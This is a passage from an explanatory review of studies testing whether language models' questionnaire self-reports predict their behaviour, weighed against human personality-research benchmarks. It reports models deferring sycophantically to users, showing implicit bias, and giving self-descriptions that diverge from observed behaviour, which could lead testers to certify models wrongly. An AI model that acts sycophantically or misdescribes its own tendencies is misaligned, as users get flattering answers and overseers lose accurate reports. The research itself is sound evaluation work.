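The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.07 to 0.18. The human and machine ratings correlated with each other at 0.51, so observers could detect real differences between the models' replies.

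The clearest example is guardedness, which self-reports did not predict at all, even though it had the most reliable human ratings and the best agreement between people and machines. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was almost two standard deviations below the average model's, but people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report score was close to average, but people rated its replies as far more guarded than most.

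The human ratings contained so much error that Contreras estimated that even a perfect self-report could correlate with them at only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the tendency. Correcting for this error made little difference except for verbosity, where the correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.71. The corrected figure is uncertain because the confidence interval for the original 0.40 ran from -0.18 to 0.70. Contreras calculated that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40.

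Verbosity here also means more than writing a lot. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies, and at 0.35 with how often the replies offered further help. Poor ratings can't explain the 0.12, because counting words doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

The results for responsiveness suggest a problem with using language models as raters. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the machine ratings but at 0.18 with the human ones, so a researcher who had used only machine ratings would have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked well. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the correlation with the machine ratings. Perhaps a shared idea of what a good assistant is like affects both how language models answer questionnaires and how they rate each other. This explanation is tentative, because the difference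 between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant and Contreras did not correct for the number of tests.

Contreras's items were closer to chatbot behaviour than Big Five items are, but most were still about general habits rather than what a model would do with a particular request.

### When the questionnaire stays in the conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues, from the same research group as Han, asked 11 models about the particular task, using questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. For the card game, for example, they asked whether the model intended "to flip cards carefully". They also gave the models a Big Five questionnaire for comparison. The tasks again measured risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias.

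For each task, the researchers wrote two versions of the planned-behaviour questions, which usually described opposite policies. For sycophancy, one version was about using independent judgement and the other about deferring to others when uncertain. Each model did 54 runs per task, half with each version, and the researchers calculated a correlation across these runs.

Kocielnik and colleagues first put the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, so the model's answers were in its prompt when it did the task, though it was not instructed to act consistently with them. The average correlation between self-report and behaviour was 0.25, or 0.40 without the implicit-bias task. They had expected that task to be an exception, because it is meant to measure associations that people cannot easily control. The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. Even the best trait for each of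 the three tasks other than implicit bias correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07.

The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

| Task | Type of question | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | -0.07 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | -0.59 | -0.66 |

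The correlation for sycophancy disappeared. Kocielnik and colleagues think the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour. When a model has just answered several questions about deferring to others, the questions and its stated intention are still in the text it is continuing, which makes it more likely to defer when a user disagrees with it. A new conversation doesn't contain that text, so it can't influence the model's behaviour.

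A further comparison supports this explanation. The models' self-reports about sycophancy were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (correlation 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour in one condition was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (-0.02). Removing the questionnaire from the conversation therefore changed what the models did much more than what they reported.

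Honesty kept most of its correlation, but the researchers call this result provisional because the two versions of the honesty questions do not describe opposite policies. One is about well-calibrated confidence, and the other is about keeping confidence stable. The figures of 0.67 and 0.53 also come from questions about attitudes, so they don't show that a model's stated intentions predict its honesty.

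The negative correlation for implicit bias may partly result from the scoring. Kocielnik and colleagues adjusted the direction of the behavioural score to match the policy in each version of the questions. A model could show the same bias in every run while agreeing with the version about avoiding bias and disagreeing with the version about following its first associations. Its behaviour would then count as breaking the policy it agreed with and following the one it rejected, which would make the correlation strongly negative even though the behaviour never changed. So the -0.66 may mean that models agree with one policy and consistently follow another. This makes it weaker evidence for the researchers' interpretation that models show more bias when they report a stronger intention to avoid it.

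The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. When the conversations were separate, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) had clearly positive correlations overall. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the most promising model in the earlier study by Han and colleagues, fell from 0.72 to -0.14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of -0.53 even within one conversation.

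Giving the models a more definite identity did not solve the problem. When the researchers replaced the small changes in settings with 30 character descriptions, self-reports generally became more consistent between conversations, but the correlation for sycophancy rose only to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell to 0.38. Every model that had lacked a positive correlation between separate conversations still lacked one.

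Before releasing a model, a tester might give it a questionnaire about sycophancy, test it in the same conversation, and find that its behaviour matches its answers. But the questionnaire won't be in the prompt when users start a new conversation, and the model may then behave quite differently.

### Evidence that models can describe themselves

Some research suggests that models can report their own tendencies, especially when training has made those tendencies strong. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices that never mentioned a tendency to take risks. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models said they were risk-seeking. They could not have copied that description from the examples, so their answers seem to have reflected what they had learned to do.

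This is consistent with the low correlations in the other studies. Betley and colleagues deliberately created a large change in behaviour, while the models that Contreras compared differed only because of how their developers had trained them. A bathroom scale that can tell an adult from a child may still be useless for ranking adults who weigh almost the same. Training models to behave differently also changed their self-reports, whereas Han and colleagues' personality instructions changed self-reports but had little effect on behaviour.

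However, instructions of that kind can change how a model writes. Contreras describes work by Greg Serapio-García and colleagues in which prompts that assigned a personality to a model shifted both its questionnaire scores and its writing in the expected directions. The prompt can affect each separately, so a model told to be extraverted may agree that it is outgoing and write cheerful posts without having a lasting trait that causes both. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that such correlations are real for some tendencies but argue that they may not hold for behaviour that depends heavily on the conversation, such as sycophancy.

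Kocielnik and colleagues also report that differences between models' self-reports were related to differences in their behaviour. They suggest that questionnaires could therefore help people choose between models, even if they cannot predict how one model's behaviour will vary. This conflicts with the other comparisons between models, by Contreras, Taubenfeld and colleagues, and Jung and colleagues, which all found mostly weak or inconsistent relationships and tested more models than the 11 that Kocielnik and colleagues used.

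*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that four older models, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3, showed "predictive validity" on a questionnaire about shopping, but it relates self-reports only to other self-reports. The models rated how useful and easy to use Amazon's product recommendations were and how likely they were to buy from Amazon again, but no model bought anything. The researchers also kept each model's earlier answers in the prompt when they asked the next question, so the answers could influence one another directly.

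### Which models do the results cover?

Developers release new models every few months, so even recent studies can describe models that many people no longer use.

| Study | Models compared | Among the newest | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 12 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3 235B | Repeated runs of each model |
| Jung and colleagues | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Different models |
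| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 25 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 | Different models, and different statements within each model |
| Contreras | 25 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Different models |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | 11 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Repeated runs of each model |

None of these studies includes a model released since mid-2026. Contreras's sample, from early 2026, has the most recent models, and the link between self-report and behaviour was still weak in it.

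It is unclear whether the link between self-reports and behaviour gets stronger as models become more capable. In Han and colleagues' study, the larger models came closer to the human pattern, but in Jung and colleagues' racism test, larger models tended to give better answers but behave worse. Neither study can separate the effect of size from that of training, because developers often change both at once. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that even updating a model could change its self-reports or its behaviour, so a correlation measured on one version may not hold for the next.

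## How should the human figure be used to judge a result about a machine?

Suppose a researcher gives a broad personality questionnaire to a range of language models, tests what they do, and finds a correlation of 0.20 between their answers and their behaviour. That is weak compared with a perfect correlation of 1, but psychologists usually find only 0.2 to 0.3 when they give people such a questionnaire. Someone who doesn't know the human figure may wrongly conclude that models are unusually bad at describing themselves.

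The human benchmark is the correlation between self-reports and behaviour in people. It is a fair standard for a model only if the human and model studies measured similar things in similar ways, and these studies often differ in ways that change the correlation.

### Different people or repeated runs

Nearly all the human figures come from comparing different people. The correlation of 0.20 between extraversion and recorded talking means that people who score higher on extraversion tend to talk a bit more than others. It doesn't measure whether one person talks more on days when she feels outgoing. Many machine studies measure something closer to this change within one person, because they correlate repeated runs of one model under different instructions.

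Self-ratings and behaviour can correlate positively within each model but negatively between models. In an invented example, model A rates its own caution at 2, 3 and 4 out of 7 in three runs, and refuses 60%, 70% and 80% of risky requests. Model B rates itself at 4, 5 and 6 and refuses 30%, 40% and 50%. The correlation within each model is 1, but model B rates itself higher on average and refuses fewer risky requests, so anyone who used self-reports to choose the more cautious model would choose the wrong one.

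Kocielnik and colleagues estimated the relationships within and between their 11 models separately, using standardised slopes, which are similar but not identical to correlations. For the planned-behaviour questions about the card game, sycophancy and honesty, slopes ranged from 0.17 to 0.53 within models and from 0.13 to 0.38 between models. Only one of the six slopes between models, 0.24 for intentions in the card game, was clearly above zero.

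For the Big Five, by contrast, the slopes within models were practically zero, but models that reported more neuroticism also took fewer risks, with a slope of 0.63. Another large slope, -0.96 for openness and implicit bias, was in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction. With 11 models and eight pairs of traits and tasks, one or two large slopes could easily be due to chance.

The human figure describes differences between people, so it should be compared with the correlation across models, which this study was too small to measure well. The near-zero correlations for the Big Five within models therefore don't show that the questionnaire predicts behaviour less well for models than for people.

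### Matching the questions and the behaviour

The right human benchmark also depends on what the researcher asked and what behaviour she recorded. A correlation of 0.25 would be typical for a broad trait but poor for a specific intention.

| What people reported | What researchers compared it with | Human correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Broad traits | Almost any outside measure (Mischel's range) | 0.20 to 0.30 |
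| Extraversion | Talking, recorded over several days | 0.20 |
| How often they do everyday acts | The same acts, recorded over several days | 0.26 on average |
| Big Five traits | Their own reports of behaviour, averaged over many moments | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Intention to do a specific act | The act, often self-reported | 0.47 |
| Intention to do a specific act | The act, observed or taken from records | A little over 0.40 |

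Kocielnik and colleagues cite Mischel for the claim that correlations between traits and behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20, but Mischel wrote 0.20 to 0.30. A broad questionnaire that correlated at 0.25 with models' behaviour would therefore exceed the human limit they cite, when it is actually in the middle of Mischel's range. For the correlation between intentions and behaviour, they use 0.47, the average from Armitage and Conner's meta-analysis, but their tasks record what a model does, so the slightly lower figure for recorded behaviour is the closer match.

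A fair comparison also depends on how much behaviour was measured. A researcher can start a model afresh hundreds of times and average away much of the chance variation that keeps human correlations low, whereas a person tires of a laboratory task, or learns it, after a few sessions. In the earlier example of averaging, extraversion correlated at 0.25 with one day's talking and at 0.55 with the average of 100 days. If a model's replies resemble each other about as much as a person's days do, a machine correlation of 0.25 based on 100 replies per model should be compared with the human figure of 0.55, and is less than half as large.

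Averaging over more replies helps predict behaviour only in the kind of situation that produced those replies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, wrote 3,200 short scenarios about 20 patterns of behaviour, such as being organised or taking financial risks. Each scenario offered two sensible options. In some scenarios, the model said what it would do itself; in others, it advised a user on everyday life or on a task; and in the rest, it carried out a task.

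The researchers tested nine models, all fairly small or from older generations. When they split the scenarios of one kind in half, the two halves gave almost the same profile across the 20 patterns, with an average correlation of 0.93. Profiles from different kinds of scenario correlated at 0.76 on average, and profiles from first-person choices correlated with those from tasks at only 0.63. A hundred more first-person choices would therefore make a model's score steadier but wouldn't show how the model carries out tasks.

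The 0.93 is a profile correlation, which Liu and colleagues calculated across the 20 patterns within each model. If every model prefers careful planning to gambling, every model will have a steady profile, even if the models hardly differ from one another. The correlation therefore doesn't measure how reliably the scenarios rank the models, which we need to know for a comparison with the human figure.

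### When models hardly differ

In the earlier example of a quiet office, rules that halved only the effect of extraversion on talking lowered a correlation of 0.30 to 0.16. The same drop occurs without any rules if a researcher studies a group whose extraversion scores are half as spread out. The correlation falls even though the questionnaire and people's self-knowledge have not changed.

Psychologists call this restriction of range. If u is the new standard deviation of the self-reports divided by the old one, then:

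new r = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Halving the spread also lowers the 0.47 correlation for intentions to 0.26. The formula assumes that the same straight line links self-report to behaviour in both groups, with the same scatter around it.

Language models may resemble a group selected for similarity, because developers train them on much the same text and towards much the same idea of a helpful assistant. In Contreras's study, the 25 models' scores for deference ran only from 1.01 to 1.98 on a five-point scale, so every model rejected the description and they differed only in how firmly. Contreras also cites work by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they answered more questions. If most models' answers move to the same end, their scores will differ little.

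Han and colleagues found that answers varied 40% less over repeated prompting after instruction training, but this measure doesn't isolate the differences between models. If the spread between models also fell by 40%, and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.30 would fall to 0.19.

Similar answers don't prove that restriction of range caused a low correlation, because the size of the differences between models matters only relative to everything else that affects the behaviour. If training narrows those other influences by the same proportion as the answers, the correlation stays the same. The share of a scale that the models use doesn't settle the question either. On one measure of honesty, Kocielnik and colleagues' models covered just 13% of the possible range, yet the honesty task gave the highest correlation in the study.

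Behaviour can also vary too little. Uttl and colleagues describe how this misled researchers studying how well people remember to carry out plans, such as buying groceries on the way home. Many of the tasks were so easy that younger adults got perfect scores, which hid their advantage over older adults. Researchers therefore reported that this kind of memory did not decline with age. In a review of more than 25 years of this research, the size of the decline a study reported correlated at 0.67 with how far such ceiling effects had limited its scores.

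Uttl and colleagues add that researchers usually recorded only success or failure, which lowers correlations further, especially when nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails. The same happens when a researcher records which of two actions a model recommends. For example, if self-reports correlate at 0.30 with an underlying tendency and both follow a bell curve, a researcher who sees only the choice would expect a correlation below 0.30.

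| How the models split between the two actions | Correlation with the choice |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.24 |
| 83% and 17% | 0.20 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.14 |

The middle row matches the lowest average agreement that Taubenfeld and colleagues found between models, which was on dilemmas that divided people evenly. In any one dilemma, a split like that does little to weaken a questionnaire's predictions. But if different models made up the minority each time, the models' averages over many dilemmas would be nearly equal, and no questionnaire could rank them.

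Restriction of range can make a low correlation less surprising, but it also makes the questionnaire less useful. If models barely differ in how impulsive their advice is, choosing between them on that basis makes little difference, even if their self-reports are perfectly accurate. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that users who switch to another assistant are unlikely to get a different view.

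### Few models, wide intervals

Personality researchers can recruit hundreds of people, but studies of models usually compare a couple of dozen at most. The table shows the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.25.

| Number of models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 11 | -0.41 to 0.74 |
| 25 | -0.16 to 0.59 |
| 50 | -0.03 to 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.06 to 0.43 |

With 25 models, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with no relationship, with the usual human figure, and with a relationship stronger than almost any in personality psychology. A researcher would need about 123 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25.

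Running each model more often doesn't solve this. The 30 runs in Contreras's study made each model's score very precise but left only 25 scores to correlate. The 25 models also came from just 17 developers, and OpenAI made four of the models. Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so a second model from the same developer adds less information than an unrelated one would.

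These 25 models may be nearly all the ones a buyer would consider. If she cares only about them, she doesn't need to generalise to others, and the interval is too wide for her purpose. She still has to allow for errors in measuring behaviour, and she will need to generalise as soon as a developer replaces one of the models.

### Links that hold for people

Human research suggests that extraverts take more risks and that people with good self-regulation rely less on stereotypes. Han and colleagues used findings like these to set the expected direction of each link between a trait and a task in models. This tests whether models resemble people, not whether their self-reports predict their behaviour.

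If agreeableness correlated with sycophancy at -0.40 across many models, Han and colleagues would count this as a miss, since agreeable people are more likely to go along with others. But a tester could use a dependable -0.40 as well as a dependable 0.40, by expecting less sycophancy from models that report more agreeableness. Their finding that only 52% of the significant links matched the human direction is therefore good evidence that models don't share the human pattern. The better evidence that self-reports don't predict models' behaviour is that about three quarters of all the links were not significant.

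Accepting links in either direction doubles the number of chance results that look like successes. A researcher can avoid this by using one set of models to find the direction and another to check it.

Human research can also make a result look too good. Kocielnik and colleagues counted a negative correlation between intentions and implicit bias, -0.59, as consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But the human correlations they cite between stated attitudes and implicit bias are usually positive, at about 0.15 to 0.25. They tested 77 combinations of model, task and question type and found a significant correlation in the direction they expected in 41. Up to 11 of those 41 came from the implicit-bias task.

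### A result below the human figure

Contreras's average correlation of 0.09 between self-reports and human ratings is easier to compare with the human figure than most results about machines are. It compares different models, just as the human figure compares different people. The questions and ratings also covered the same five tendencies, so the study doesn't depend on links that researchers found in people.

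The closest human counterpart is probably Vazire and Mehl's 0.26, for students' ratings of their own everyday acts. Both studies asked about general habits and then sampled behaviour, and their samples were about equally noisy. The human ratings of the models' replies had a reliability between 0.31 and 0.62. In the earlier example of talking, reaching that range would require averaging over two to six days.

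The 95% confidence interval around the average correlation of 0.09 has an upper end of 0.18, a little below both 0.20 and 0.26. It is narrower than the intervals in the table above because averaging the five correlations partly cancels out their errors. Among the separate tendencies, only guardedness has an interval that excludes 0.20, with an upper end of 0.16. The intervals for responsiveness, boldness and verbosity all extend beyond 0.45.

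The margin is thin, because if the 25 models carried only as much information as 17 unrelated ones, the interval would be about a fifth wider and would reach the lower human figure of 0.20. Correcting for noise in the ratings would raise the upper end to roughly 0.27, but the human figures of 0.20 and 0.26 also come from noisy records of behaviour and would rise after the same correction. Restriction of range may have lowered the result for deference, but it is less likely to explain the result for guardedness, on which the models' self-reports ranged from 2.77 to 4.67.

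The models in this study probably described themselves less accurately than people do, but the data do not show that the gap is large. The data rule out an average near 0.47, but that comparison is less relevant because Contreras asked about habits, not intentions to do a specific thing.

### A result that seems to match it

Kocielnik and colleagues report that models reach "human-level coherence" when they answer planned-behaviour questions and do the task in the same conversation. The average correlation between answers and behaviour, excluding the implicit-bias task, was 0.40. The comparison is fair in one respect, because they compared specific questions about models with specific questions about people. For the intention questions alone, the correlations were 0.22 for the card game, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.56 for honesty. These average about 0.43, almost exactly the human figure for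 recorded behaviour.

But the 0.40 describes repeated runs of the same model, and much of the variation between runs arose because the researchers switched between two versions of the questions. When the questions about independent judgement came before the sycophancy task, the models almost never deferred to the user, and 99.7% of the runs had the lowest possible score. The scores covered the whole scale when the questions about deferring came first.

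To check how much this mattered, the researchers paired runs that had the same settings but different versions of the questions, then tested whether a larger difference in stated intention went with a larger difference in behaviour. For the card game it did, with a correlation of 0.46. For sycophancy the correlation was -0.02, which suggests that the original 0.47 came mainly from the switch between the two sets of questions. In human studies everyone usually answers the same questions, so a switch like this can't raise the correlation.

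The confidence interval, 0.37 to 0.43, is also misleadingly narrow because it is based on hundreds of runs rather than on the 11 models. The correlations for individual models ranged from -0.53 to 0.75 over all the tasks, so another 11 models could give a very different average.

Leaving the questionnaire in the conversation is a more debatable problem, because people remember questionnaires too, and stating an intention may influence what they do later. But in most human studies, days or weeks pass before the behaviour, and people don't have their answers in front of them when they act. Separate conversations are closer to those studies, and the correlation for sycophancy disappeared when the conversations were separate.

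In the study, specific questions predicted how a model's behaviour varied within a conversation much better than Big Five scores did. This is a narrower finding than "human-level coherence" suggests. The 0.40 doesn't show that models know their own tendencies as well as people know theirs.

### Unusual is different from unreliable

A fair comparison can show whether the gap between a model's self-report and its behaviour is unusual, but whether the self-report is good enough to rely on depends on the decision and on what other evidence is available. Suppose a developer wants the less sycophantic of two models, and self-reports correlate with sycophancy at 0.25 across models. The formula for pairs implies that choosing the model that reports less sycophancy will be right about 58% of the time. That is as good as many human questionnaires, but the developer would still choose the more sycophantic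 model about 42% of the time.

One can reasonably argue that we should expect no more of a model than of a person, because behaviour has many causes and even an honest, well-informed self-report leaves most of it unexplained. Psychologists don't discard a questionnaire for correlating with behaviour at 0.25, and a stricter rule for machines could mean discarding information that is easy to collect. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports can help people choose between models, although their slopes between models give only weak support for this. They also warn that a tester who uses self-reports in place of behavioural tests could wrongly certify a model as safe.

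Others would hold machines to a higher standard because testers can observe them directly. An employer can't watch an applicant work for a hundred days before hiring her, so a weak questionnaire may be among the best evidence available, but a tester can run a hundred conversations with a model in an afternoon. Contreras argues that claims about a model's caution or helpfulness should be based on ratings of what it does, and says the questionnaire should not be used to select models or certify their safety.

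Contreras's data show that even a small test of behaviour can rank models more accurately than a self-report. The 151 raters received $2.50 each, less than $400 in total, to judge replies from all 25 models. With reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62, their ratings should put two models in the right order 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 58% for a self-report that correlates at 0.25 with behaviour. This comparison applies only to requests like those in the study.

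The number of decisions also matters. A company that picks one model makes a single choice, so small gains can't add up as they do for a store with thousands of customers. If the company chooses badly, the same fault can recur in every conversation. Taubenfeld and colleagues raise a similar concern about advice, since a model that always takes one side of a dilemma pushes millions of users the same way.

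Many decisions also depend on how often a model does something, which a correlation can't show. Liu and colleagues converted questionnaire scores and choices to percentages and found an average gap of 22.7 points. The gap was largest, at 47.5 points, for acting rashly when upset, where the models often reported more impulsiveness than they showed. The human correlations don't show whether 22.7 points is a large gap. The gap is also hard to interpret because a rating of 4 out of 5 for being organised doesn't correspond to any particular share of organised choices.

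For a practical decision, the higher standard is more convincing wherever a good test exists. Tests also have limits, since a model's choices in first-person scenarios only partly match how it carries out tasks. Some behaviour is too rare or dangerous to test realistically. Without records of that behaviour, nobody can find out how well a self-report predicts it, even though a self-report may seem like the only option.

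When a model's behaviour can be tested, a tester can check how much the self-report adds to the test's prediction. Suppose a short test correlates at 0.70 with the model's long-run behaviour and a questionnaire correlates at 0.25. If their errors are unrelated, the best combination of the two correlates at 0.71.
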